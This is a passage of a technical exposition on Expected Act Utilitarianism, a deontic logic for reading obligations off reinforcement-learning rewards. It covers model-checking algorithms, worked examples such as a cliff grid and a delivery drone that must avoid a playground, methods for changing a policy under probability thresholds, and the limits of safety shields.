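The logic they designed for this purpose, Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), is a deontic logic, which means it has a symbol for "ought". *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), an earlier paper on self-driving cars, explains why engineers need such a symbol. "The car will change lanes" may be true because the car is about to skid. "The car can change lanes" may be true of a car that stays in its lane. "The car sees to it that it changes lanes" means that the car's own action ensures the change. "The car ought to change lanes" may be true even if it never does. Engineers usually write specifications in temporal logics, which have an operator for necessity. That operator can't express obligation, because whatever is necessarily true is true, and agents sometimes violate their obligations.

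EAU represents time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment, and each infinite path from the root is a history. We turn an MDP into such a tree by unrolling it from its initial state, adding a new moment for every visit to a state. If the hospital robot tries the long way and ends up back at s0, it is in the same state but at a later moment.

An action is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has taken it. An agent sees to it that A if A holds in every one of those histories. In a world with chance, hardly any action can meet this condition for a plain outcome. The robot can't see to it that it reaches the ward, because it may get stuck whichever way it goes. But A can also be a PCTL formula, and by going "short", the robot sees to it that P≥0.7[F ward].

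To define "ought", EAU also needs a ranking of actions. Each history has a value, and the quality of an action K at a moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

where the sum runs over the moments m′ that may come next and the maximum runs over the actions K′ available at m′. Where later choices no longer affect the value, Q(K) is just the average value of the histories in K, weighted by their probabilities. An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher quality. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

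Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate these definitions with a tree of five histories. At the first moment, the agent can take K1 or K2. K2 leads to a history worth 10 or one worth 5, with equal probability. K1 leads to a second moment, where the agent can take K3, which is worth 7 for certain, or K4, which is worth 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3. The qualities are

Q(K2) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

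Q(K4) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

Q(K1) = max(7, 6.8) = 7

so K2 is the only optimal action at the first moment. A statement B is true in both of its histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B. Another statement, H, is true in only one of them, the history worth 10. The agent has no obligation to ensure H, but it does have one to ensure that H comes true with probability at least 0.5.

### Why the optimal action is the Bellman-optimal one

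In reinforcement learning, the value of a history is usually the discounted sum of its rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one received now, for some discount factor γ below 1. With values of this kind, the quality of an action becomes

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · (R(m′) + γ · max Q(K′))

where R(m′) is the reward for entering the state visited at m′. Every moment in the tree is a visit to some state of the MDP, and Pr(m′ | m) is the MDP's own transition probability. The possible futures after a visit to a state don't depend on when the visit takes place, so we can replace moments with states. The result is the Bellman equation for rewards, the counterpart of the equations for Pmax and Pmin: the quality of an action is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted quality of the best action after it.

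Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the two definitions rank the actions in the same way, and an action is optimal in EAU exactly when it is Bellman-optimal in the MDP. A program can therefore find the optimal actions by value iteration on a finite MDP, without building the infinite tree.

### Horty's logic and the first checker

EAU adapts a logic from the philosopher John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). Its operator for "sees to it that" is named after Brian Chellas, who studied the logic of imperatives in the 1960s. Horty's theory uses a dominance ordering rather than expected values. He had adopted this ordering from decision theory in *Agency and obligation*. Roughly, one action dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, the first action's worst history is at least as good as the second's best.

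Dominance rarely ranks actions when chance has a large influence. In the five-history tree, K2 can turn out worse than K1 (5 against 8) or better (10 against 4), so neither action dominates the other and both count as optimal. Because one history of K1 doesn't satisfy B, the agent is no longer obliged to ensure B. The two actions can still be ranked by their expected values, which are 7.5 and 7.

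In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, and described a first algorithm for checking obligations. In one example, a car behind a slower one can stay in its lane or overtake through the oncoming lane. It ought to stay, because staying removes the risk of a head-on collision. If it overtakes anyway, it ought to get back into its lane. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, they derived from Intel's rules that a car may facilitate an accident, and they ran an implemented checker on a highway-driving controller. The models in both papers leave some events open but attach no probabilities to them, so an obligation such as P≥0.6[F g] can't be expressed.

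### Having an obligation and meeting it

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that in EAU, an agent that ought to ensure A and ought to ensure B also ought to ensure both together, and the reverse holds too. They also prove that an agent never has conflicting obligations, because if it ought to ensure both A and not-A, every history of an optimal action would have to satisfy a contradiction, which is impossible. This is convenient for a checker, but it means that EAU can't express a dilemma. If a reward trades off fast delivery against safe delivery, the derived obligations contain only the result of that trade-off.

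Under another principle, an agent ought to ensure whatever is true in every case. This is normal for logics of this type, but it produces many trivial obligations, such as an obligation to start in the starting state. Horty's logic addresses this with a second operator, the deliberative "sees to it that". An agent deliberatively sees to it that A only if its action guarantees A and A could also have turned out false. EAU doesn't include this operator, but a similar condition on its obligations would require that at least one available action fail to guarantee A, which is the idea behind an informative threshold.

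Read literally, the formula that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas print for the principle that "ought" implies "can" means that an agent which ought to ensure A does ensure A. Their proof shows only that some available action would ensure it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, include the word "possibly" in the corresponding principle for their own logic. The five-history tree shows why the word is needed. At the first moment, the agent ought to ensure B whether or not it takes K2, but if it takes K1, it doesn't ensure B.

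According to Makarova and Abbas, an agent has an obligation if the optimal policy would satisfy it, and meets the obligation if it does act optimally. Which obligations the agent has depends only on the model and the reward, but to check that it meets them we have to look at its own policy, which may be far from optimal if the agent is badly trained. An agent can sometimes meet an obligation without acting optimally. If the reward favours "short", the hospital robot has a derived obligation to reach the ward with probability at least 0.7, and a robot that goes "long" also meets this obligation, though it collects less reward.

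### The algorithm

To check whether an agent has an obligation to ensure A, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program goes through these steps:

1. It runs value iteration on the rewards to find every optimal action in the starting state.
2. For each of these actions, it builds a version of the model in which the agent must take that action first and can do anything afterwards.
3. It asks the model checker PRISM whether A holds in each version.
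4. If A holds in all of them, the agent has the obligation. If A fails in any of them, it doesn't.

The agent can choose any actions after its first, so PRISM compares a lower bound with Pmin, the minimum probability over all later behaviour. A first action therefore guarantees P≥p[F g] only if the agent reaches g with probability at least p whatever it does afterwards.

Suppose the hospital robot earns r for a delivery and loses 1 for each move. Without discounting, "short" earns 0.7r − 1 on average, and going "long" every time earns 0.9r − 2.25. If r is 5, "short" is optimal and guarantees delivery with probability 0.7. If r is 10, "long" is optimal, and the optimal policy delivers the medicine in 90% of runs. But the first "long" guarantees only 0.86, because the worst the robot can do afterwards is go "short" if it returns to the junction. The two figures differ because the guarantee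 must hold whatever the robot chooses later, whereas actions are ranked on the assumption that it will choose well. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called this a shortcoming and added obligations that depend on the whole policy.

At r = 6.25, the two ways earn the same, so both are optimal, and the robot's obligation is only what both guarantee, a probability of 0.7. The first step can miss such a tie because value iteration returns approximate numbers. A program that kept only "long" would then report an obligation at 0.86 that the robot doesn't have.

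### The cliff grid

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a small grid:

| 0 (cliff) | 0 (cliff) | 0 (cliff) | 0 (cliff) | 0 (cliff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 (start) | 11 (wall) | 12 | 13 (wall) | 14 (goal) |
| 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The agent can try to go up, down, left or right. It succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. If it would run into a wall or off the grid, it stays where it is. It can't return to the start after leaving it. A run ends at the cliff or the goal.

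Two routes of six moves lead around the walls, one through the upper row and one through the lower row. In the upper row, every action has at least a 10% chance of going over the cliff. To reach the goal safely, an agent should therefore go down first.

One of the obligations that the program found was to ensure P≥0.6[F 15], where 15 is the cell below the start. To see what it reveals, we can work out the worst case for each first move, taking the whole top row as cliff. After "down", the agent is at 15 with probability 0.7, at 5 with probability 0.1 and still at the start with probability 0.2, because slips to the left and right are blocked. At 5, an agent that keeps going up almost never gets to 15. At the start, the worst policy for reaching 15 is also to keep going up. Each attempt moves the agent to 15 with probability 0.1 and leaves it at the start with probability 0.2, so it ends up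 at 15 with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The worst case after "down" is therefore

0.7 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.725

After "up", the agent slips down to 15 with probability 0.1 and stays at the start with probability 0.2, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.125. After "left" or "right", it stays at the start with probability 0.8, which gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2.

The same model also gives the best case for the goal:

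| First move | Reaches 15, worst later policy | Reaches the goal, best later policy |
|---|---|---|
| down | 0.725 | 0.95 |
| left or right | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| up | 0.125 | 0.73 |

"Down" is the only first move that guarantees a probability of 0.6. Since the agent has this obligation, "down" must be its only optimal first move, so we can infer from the formula that the reward favours the route away from the cliff. The result would also hold if the agent had to repeat its first move until it left the start. In that case, "down" would guarantee 0.875, "left" and "right" 0.5, and "up" still 0.125.

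Shea-Blymyer and Abbas comment that the formula doesn't seem directly related to the agent's task but gives insight into its values. They are certainly right about the task, since 15 is just a cell on the way. But passing through a cell doesn't establish that the agent aims to be there.

The program also found an obligation about the goal itself, to ensure "not P≤0.6[F 14]". This reveals nothing about the first move, because the formula holds whatever the agent does first, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out. A negated upper bound on an MDP means only that some policy exceeds the bound, and even after "up", the best later policy reaches the goal with probability 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the obligation would at least have ruled out "up".

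A positive lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal would be more natural, but the first-action definition rules out almost all such bounds. If the agent goes down and then maximizes its chance of reaching the cliff, it reaches the goal in fewer than 1% of runs. So even P≥0.01[F 14] isn't a derived obligation of this agent, although its best policy reaches the goal about 95% of the time. The first move largely determines whether the agent reaches a cell next to the start, but later moves matter far more for a goal six moves away. The definition doesn't account for how the agent would choose those later moves.

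### Searching for interesting obligations

A designer who suspects that an agent has a particular obligation can check the formula for it. But Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wanted to find obligations that a designer wouldn't think of. They imagine a nurse robot whose designer expects it to have an obligation to help a patient eventually, and is surprised to find that it also has an obligation to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4.

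Listing all obligations doesn't work, because even a small limit on length can allow more than 100,000 formulas, most of them worthless. A typical random one from the cliff grid was the obligation to ensure "not P≥0.8[13 until 0]", meaning that the probability of the agent staying in cell 13 until it goes over the cliff must be below 0.8. Cell 13 is a wall and the agent starts elsewhere, so this probability is 0 whatever the agent does.

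Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns which formulas a particular person finds interesting. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good candidates when each evaluation takes a lot of time or effort, as it does here because a person must score each formula from 0 to 100. The tool fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict a new formula's score, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines formulas to find a promising one. The tool checks that the agent has the obligation the formula expresses, and the person scores it.

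Four graduate students in computer science, all familiar with formal logic and MDPs, tried the tool on the cliff grid. They judged whether the agent's obligations matched what they would expect of a system trained to avoid obstacles and reach the goal. Each student scored 10 random valid formulas and then took part in 20 rounds of optimisation. Finally, each scored 10 formulas from the trained tool mixed with 10 new random ones.

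The tool's formulas got a mean score of 66, compared with 13 for the random ones. Of the five formulas that each of the four students rated highest, 19 out of 20 (95%) came from the tool. Only 5% of the formulas in the lowest-rated quarter did.

These results show that the tool learned to avoid formulas that people find pointless. This was fairly easy because most random formulas were trivial, and a simple filter for trivial formulas might have achieved much of the same result. There is less evidence that the tool can distinguish good formulas from very good ones. Its predicted scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the students' scores over all formulas, but only 0.16 among the formulas it had generated, so most of the overall correlation seems to come from the difference between random and generated formulas. The tool also tended to repeat itself once it had found a cell that a student cared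 about, and it learned more slowly when the first 10 formulas were all dull.

A high score also does not mean that a formula is informative about the agent's choice. For a student interested in whether the agent reaches its goal, the trained tool produced the goal formula that holds after any first move. People may reasonably want to know that the goal is still within reach, but that depends on the grid, not on which first move the agent chose.

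### Loose bounds

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also report that the tool had difficulty learning to tighten probability bounds. If an agent ought to ensure both P≥0.3[F g] and P≥0.9[F g], the second is more interesting because it implies the first. They suggest penalising loose bounds or searching for the tightest one.

In the cliff grid, an obligation with a low enough probability bound doesn't distinguish between the agent's first moves. The agent has an obligation to ensure P≥p[F 15] for every p up to 0.725. For p between 0.2 and 0.725, only "down" guarantees it. For p between 0.125 and 0.2, "left" and "right" also guarantee it, so the obligation rules out only "up". For p at or below 0.125, every first move guarantees it, so the obligation is trivial.

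A more direct remedy is to leave out the threshold and ask for the probability. *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, describes the queries Pmin=? and Pmax=?, which return the values of Pmin and Pmax. We can run Pmin=?[F 15] once for each optimal first move and take the smallest answer, which is the highest threshold at which the agent has the obligation. If we also run it for the remaining first moves, we learn which thresholds are informative. In the cliff grid, this takes four queries per cell. A search is still useful for deciding which events to ask about, but we don't need it to guess the thresholds.

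### A later logic that includes knowledge

The agent in the cliff grid always knows which cell it is in. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, which also derives obligations from the highest expected value but takes into account what the agent knows. One of its test cases is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft against a flood, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, one miner dies. If value is the number of miners saved, blocking one shaft is worth either ten or zero, an average of five, while blocking neither is worth nine. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, but if they learn that the miners are in A, they ought to block A.

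This logic treats every possibility an agent can't rule out as equally likely, so it has no direct way to represent a move that succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips with probability 0.1 in each other direction. Cignarale plans to add probabilities later. The logic also attaches obligations to actions instead of outcomes, which matters when actions tie. If "short" and "long" earned the hospital robot the same reward, the robot would have one obligation to go "short" and another to go "long", and it couldn't meet both. Under EAU, it would have a single obligation to reach the ward with probability at least 0.7.

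Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use beliefs to separate two senses of "ought" that EAU does not distinguish. In their example, a doctor gives a patient an anaesthetic that is deadly after a recent meal, because the chart wrongly suggests that the patient hasn't eaten. The doctor ought to have refused given the facts, but made the right choice given what the doctor believed. EAU has only one set of probabilities, those in the MDP. If the real floor is more slippery than the model, the derived obligations apply to an agent in the model and may not match what the reward would favour on the real floor.

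### Can a reward create an obligation?

The main objection to reading obligations off a reward is that the reward can be bad. Suppose a designer made a sign error and rewarded the agent in the cliff grid for going over the cliff. Its optimal first move would be "up". After that move, even the most careful policy reaches the goal with probability only 0.73, so the agent would have an "obligation" to go over the cliff with probability at least 0.27. Nobody would say that it ought to do this in the ordinary sense.

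The objection is right about the word but doesn't undermine the method. A derived obligation describes what the reward favours and doesn't justify it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that "utilitarian" refers only to how the logic evaluates histories and doesn't commit it to an ethical theory. They aim to make explicit the values that a designer has built into a reward, perhaps without noticing. An obligation to go over the cliff would be very useful for this purpose, because it would expose the error in the reward before anyone used the agent.

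The description can replace a judgement about what the agent should do only if we already trust the reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) concede that even a carefully designed reward may not produce the obligations its designers want, because it may have to balance several requirements.

We might try to defend the stronger reading by assuming a second, ideal reward, separate from the agent's task reward, that is highest when the agent does what it really ought to do. Makarova and Abbas consider this and find it circular. To say which histories should get the most reward, we need a criterion for which histories are best, and the obligation was supposed to express that criterion. They concede that this seems to make the second reward unnecessary, which goes against the basic idea of Horty's logic that obligations come from values. Their own algorithm never constructs such a reward. A designer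 writes the requirement directly as a PCTL formula, and the agent collects as much of its ordinary reward as it can while satisfying the formula.

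## A delivery drone and a playground: checking and changing a whole policy

The best policy in the cliff grid reaches the goal about 95% of the time, yet the agent has no derived obligation to reach it with even 1% probability, because EAU's original definition fixes only the first action. This definition is too weak for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which normally follows the same policy throughout its run. In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added strategic obligations, which depend on the whole policy. They also wrote a program that checks these obligations and another that changes a policy until it meets a requirement.

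### Strategic obligations

A policy is optimal if it takes an optimal action at every moment. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if every optimal policy ensures A.

The five-history tree shows the difference if K3 is worth 10 instead of 7. K1 has a quality of 10, higher than K2's 7.5, so an agent that always acts optimally takes K1 and then K3. This leads to a single history, and the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure whatever is true there. Under the first-action definition it has no such obligation, because after K1 it could still take K4. Similarly, a hospital robot that earns 10 per delivery has a strategic obligation to reach the ward with probability 0.9, whereas its first "long" action guarantees only 0.86.

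The extended logic also has an operator for what an agent can ensure. An agent "strategically sees to it that" A if it has some policy that would ensure A, even if it never follows that policy. For a threshold such as P≥0.8[F ward], this operator holds if some policy meets the threshold, while the strategic obligation holds if the reward-optimal policies meet it.

John Horty introduced obligations of this kind in *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, and used them to analyse a debate about whether an agent's obligations depend on what it will do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives an example in which you are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing you can do is accept and be pleasant, but if you accept, you will in fact get drunk and ruin the wedding, which is worse than declining. Possibilists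 hold that you ought to accept because you could behave well, while actualists hold that you ought to decline because you won't.

EAU gives the possibilist's answer, since it ranks each action by the best that can follow. Under the first-action definition, you ought to accept but have no obligation to be pleasant, because accepting doesn't guarantee that you will be. Under the strategic definition, you ought to do both. To get the actualist's answer, a modeller would have to treat the drinking as chance instead of a choice. The same problem arises with a badly trained agent, because its strategic obligations describe an optimal agent with the same reward, and its own later actions may be very different.

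### The algorithm and its tie-breaking rule

The program for strategic obligations is simpler than the one for first actions:

1. It runs value iteration on the rewards to find an optimal policy.
2. It deletes every action that this policy doesn't take.
3. It asks the model checker Storm whether the formula holds in what is left.

This leaves a Markov chain, where a negated bound is equivalent to the opposite bound. As a strategic obligation, the cliff-grid formula "not P≤0.6[F 14]" therefore means that the optimal policy itself reaches the goal with probability above 0.6.

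The program assumes that there is only one optimal policy. If there are several, a tie-breaking rule picks one, and the result can depend on the rule. When the hospital robot earns 6.25 per delivery, "always short" and "always long" earn the same, so under the definition its strategic obligation goes no higher than 0.7. If the rule picks "always long", the program still reports an obligation at 0.8. Numerical errors aside, the program can report an obligation that doesn't exist but can't miss one that does, because a formula that holds for every optimal policy also holds for the one the program keeps.

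Many ties are harmless. Makarova and Abbas found two optimal policies in a small robot model, but they differed in only one state and gave the same probability of reaching the target. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention the option of having the program return "yes" only if all optimal policies pass. One way is to remove every non-optimal action from the model and then compute Pmin. With discounted rewards, any policy that uses only optimal actions is optimal, so this Pmin is the highest threshold at which the agent has the obligation. The program would also need a rule for how close the computed values of two actions must be to count as tied.

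To test the program on a large model, they used the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their model approximated the system from recorded runs of a random policy. It had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over 3 million transitions. They checked 20 formulas about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, and listed the times for seven. On a laptop processor from 2011, checking a strategic obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds. Checking whether some policy ensures the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, because Storm has to search the full model rather than the chain for a single policy, which has fewer than 200,000 transitions.

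The published results report how long the checks took but not whether each formula held, so they show that the check is practical but don't show what the cart's obligations are. One of the formulas says that a probability is below 0.7, and another says that the same probability is at least 0.7. The optimal policy satisfies exactly one of them, but an agent may be able to ensure either, using a different policy for each.

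### The drone

The main example is a drone that has to carry biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The city is a grid of 16 cells plus the hospital. The drone can try to go up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The wind pushes it in each of the other directions with probability 0.1, according to *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024), a short paper on the same example. The drone earns 10 points for every step it spends at the hospital and loses 1 for every step elsewhere.

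The quickest route leads over a children's playground, where contamination would do particular harm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore require the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75:

P≥0.75[G not playground]

The policy with the highest expected utility, about 142, avoids the playground with probability 0.01. The highest achievable probability of avoiding it is 0.998, on a route almost twice as long. Passing the threshold therefore shows at least that a policy is not the one that maximises expected utility.

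The wind can push the drone in any direction, whichever way it tries to go, so it eventually reaches the hospital with probability 1. We would therefore learn nothing about the drone's choices by checking a requirement to reach the hospital. The drone also can't stay safe by hovering, as the hospital robot could by waiting, because the wind would eventually push it over the playground. It can avoid the playground only by reaching the hospital first, which is why even the most cautious policy earns a utility of about 110.

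The requirement is an imposed obligation. If we ran the checking program on the drone's reward, it would report nearly the opposite, a strategic obligation to fly over the playground with probability at least 0.98. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy and leave the reward as it is. The drone then meets the requirement, but the playground route still earns more reward. Training the drone further on that reward alone would push it back toward that route.

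### Three ways of changing the policy

They represent the policy as 64 numbers, the probabilities of each of the four actions in each of the 16 cells. For each number, they compute how fast the probability of avoiding the playground changes when the number changes. Together, these rates are the probability gradient, which points in the direction in which the drone should shift its choices to avoid the playground more often. The utility gradient does the same for expected utility. They tried three ways of searching for a good policy:

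- **Line search.** Take the most cautious policy and the reward-optimal one, and try 100 steps on the straight line between them.
- **Averaged gradients.** Start from the reward-optimal policy and follow the average of the two gradients.
- **Alternating gradients.** Follow the probability gradient while the policy is below the threshold and the utility gradient while it is above.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
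|---|---|---|
| Reward optimum | 0.01 | 142 |
| Best from line search | 0.998 | about 110 |
| Averaged gradients | almost 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The line search found no acceptable policy better than the cautious one it started from. Utility fell as the policy moved away from the cautious end and rose again only after about 40 steps, and the policies broke the requirement from about step 50. This is probably because blending two routes cell by cell makes the drone go back and forth between them.

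Averaging the gradients makes the drone much more cautious than required, and the method doesn't guarantee that it reaches the threshold. The alternating method targets the threshold directly and needs only one gradient per step. But its probability swings around 0.75, so the designer has to check whether the final policy meets the threshold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also varied the step size and the number of derivatives used. With only one derivative, the policy hardly changed. In the 20 settings with at least 16 derivatives, the final probability was between 0.75 and 0.82 and the utility between 107 and 119, so "almost 120" is near the top of what the method achieves.

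A much simpler policy does about as well. Suppose the drone tosses a weighted coin before take-off, and follows the most cautious policy with probability 0.75 and the reward-optimal one otherwise. It then avoids the playground with probability

0.75 × 0.998 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.751

and its expected utility is about 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 142 = 118.

This coin also shows what the threshold permits. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made the requirement probabilistic because the wind can make an absolute one unachievable. But the wind alone forces the drone over the playground in only 0.2% of runs, while a drone that just meets the threshold flies there in 25%, and nearly all of those flights result from its policy. An algorithm that maximises utility under a threshold tends to use up the violations it allows. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk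 that stakeholders accept. If stakeholders want the drone to avoid the playground whenever the wind allows, the threshold should be close to 0.998.

Abbas and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per gradient, and the policy settled after about 300 steps, or 90 seconds. They suggest that a drone could adapt to new obligations while in use, since obligations should rarely change, but say this needs more experiments. Each step would also take longer for a larger city.

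### Why the best policy may randomise

Without a threshold, an agent never needs to randomise to get the most reward. With one, it may. Suppose the hospital robot earns 5 per delivery, loses 1 per move and has to reach the ward with probability at least 0.8. Its policies compare as follows:

| Policy | P(F ward) | Expected reward | Passes at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.7 | 2.5 | no |
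| Always long | 0.9 | 2.25 | yes |
| Long once, then short | 0.86 | 2.3 | yes |
| Short with probability 4/9 at each visit to s0 | 0.8 | 2.375 | yes |

If w is again the probability that the robot leaves s0 through the side corridor, its expected reward is 2.5 − 0.25w. The reward falls as w rises, but the requirement is met only if w is at least 0.5. The best policy therefore has w = 0.5, which the robot achieves by going "short" with probability 4/9 each time it is at s0. No policy without randomness can match this, even with memory, because it can only go "long" some number of times before it goes "short", which gives w = 0, 0.8, 0.96 and so on.

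A designer can't get the same result by adding a penalty for getting stuck to the reward. With a penalty of c, "always short" earns 2.5 − 0.3c and "always long" earns 2.25 − 0.1c. If c is below 1.25, the robot goes short and misses the threshold, and if it is above 1.25, the robot goes long and overshoots. At exactly 1.25, every value of w earns the same reward, so the robot has no reason to choose 0.5. This supports Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's case for stating the requirement separately instead of adjusting rewards until the behaviour looks right.

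A policy often needs only a little randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz that if a problem has one constraint, and the reward and the constraint have the same discount factor, some optimal policy uses at most one more action than a deterministic policy. The hospital robot's policy fits this pattern, with two actions at s0 and one at s1. The theorem doesn't cover the drone, whose utility is discounted while its probability of avoiding the playground is not.

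The timing of the randomisation also doesn't affect the averages. A hospital robot that tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to choose between "always short" and "always long" also has w = 0.5. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) notes that in an MDP, policies that randomise along the way and policies that randomise once at the start can always reproduce each other. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a commuter who has two requirements when choosing between train and bike, one of which is to get to work within 40 minutes with high probability. For very general kinds of requirements, choosing at random from a limited number of deterministic policies is enough to meet any combination that can be met.

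Checking several requirements separately can be misleading. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains that a policy that saves time may waste energy, and vice versa, so neither policy necessarily meets limits on both. Suppose the hospital also wants its robot to make at most 1.7 moves on average. "Always short" meets this limit and "always long" meets the 0.8 threshold, but neither meets both. The average number of moves is 1 + 1.25w, which is 1.625 for the 4/9 policy, so that policy meets both requirements. If the limit were 1.5 moves, w could be at most 0.4, and no policy would meet both requirements, although each could still be met by itself.

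Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, gave algorithms that decide whether a single policy can meet several probability thresholds at once. This is easier when policies may randomise. If they may also use memory, a linear program decides in polynomial time whether one of them meets several reachability thresholds. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) proves that the corresponding question for deterministic memoryless policies is NP-complete even with two objectives, so no efficient general method is known.

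Requirements in full PCTL, where one probability bound can occur inside another, are harder still. According to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if a policy with memory and randomness satisfies such a formula. The paper gives a method for a restricted set of safety formulas with nested bounds, which finds a safe policy whenever some policy satisfies every bound by a margin.

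### Changing one state at a time

In 2025, Makarova and Abbas instead searched only among deterministic memoryless policies. Their algorithm starts from a policy that meets the requirement and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it computes the probability of success for every available action, assuming the agent follows its current policy afterwards. It discards the actions that fall below the threshold and switches to the best remaining action if this increases utility. It stops when a full round changes nothing.

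They prove that the result is a local optimum, meaning that no switch in a single state would increase utility without breaking the requirement. A policy that differs in several states may still be better. They justify leaving out randomised policies by noting that a deterministic optimal policy often exists. This is true of plain reward maximisation, but for the hospital robot at a threshold of 0.8, the best policy their method could return is "always long", with a reward of 2.25, while a randomised policy achieves 2.375.

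They tested the algorithm on two small models and listed all policies to find the true optimum for comparison. In a model with four states, the algorithm found the optimum for both requirements. One requirement was to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4. The utility rose from 69.98 to 71.05, and the probability from 0.44 to 1. The other was to reach a different state with probability at least 0.56 without passing through the first state. The best policy met this threshold exactly, with a utility of 69.98.

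The second model was a robot grid with six states. When the robot was required to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a utility of 26.03, although the best acceptable policy has 78.71. One likely reason is that the algorithm applies the threshold in the state where it considers a switch. The requirement applies only at the start, so it allows the best policy, under which the robot reaches the target with probability 0.5 from the start but 0 from some later states. The algorithm may reject the switches that lead to that policy.

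In other cases, the same test is not strict enough. Suppose an agent gets from the start state to a state t with probability 0.9 and fails otherwise. At t, it can take a slow action that always succeeds or a fast one that succeeds with probability 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, the fast action passes the test at t, but the probability of success from the start drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The proof relies on the test to keep every policy within the requirement, which this example shows it doesn't always do. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their experiments. Anyone who uses the algorithm should do the same, or check that the policy meets the requirement from the start state before accepting each switch, which means solving one more system of linear equations.

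To escape local optima, they let the algorithm sometimes choose at random among the actions that pass the test. In the robot grid, they also required the robot to reach another goal with probability at least 0.85 without first entering a hazard. In one run, the algorithm made a change that lowered utility slightly, from 149.71 to 149.53, and then found the optimum of 168.42. With the best setting, 42 of 100 runs reached the optimum. If the algorithm explores forever, it will eventually find the best policy, but they concede that this is little more than brute force.

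### Unknown rewards and a shield

So far, the designer has known the rewards in advance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested the alternating method on agents that had to discover the rewards. They generated 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each had 10 walls, 10 pits that cost 10 points and ended the run, 10 coins worth 5 points each, and a goal worth 10. The agent had to avoid all coins with probability above 0.75. They chose this requirement because it conflicts with the reward. While the agent explored, a shield blocked any action that would have violated the requirement.

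The average probability of avoiding the coins rose towards 0.75 but levelled off below it, so the agent must have failed in at least one grid. Its policy may not be at fault, because if coins surround the start in some grids, there may be no policy that avoids them often enough. We would need Pmax for each grid to know whether any policy could have succeeded there.

They then left out the probability gradient, so that the agent learned only to increase its reward while the shield prevented violations. The agent never took a forbidden action. But without the shield, its policy would have avoided the coins with an average probability below 0.2. The agent had no reason to learn to avoid the coins, because the shield did it instead.

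A shield that works as intended removes the choices that would lead to a failure, so every remaining policy passes. A pass or a good record under the shield is therefore evidence only about the shield. To learn about the agent, we have to check its policy in the model without the shield. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that the shield must either stay on permanently or be replaced by a policy trained to meet the requirement without it.

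All these methods need a model that lists every state. For larger environments, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, and add "normative restraining bolts", which penalise the agent for violating norms.

### A formula that permits too much

The drone's cargo can undergo a safety inspection at a checkpoint elsewhere in the city. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to let the drone fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint, and wrote this as

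if P≥0.75[F playground], then P≥0.9[F checkpoint]

They read the formula as a choice between avoiding the playground and visiting the checkpoint. They already had a policy that avoids the playground with probability 0.75 and has a utility of almost 120. The best policy they found that visits the checkpoint had a utility below 40, so they chose the first policy.

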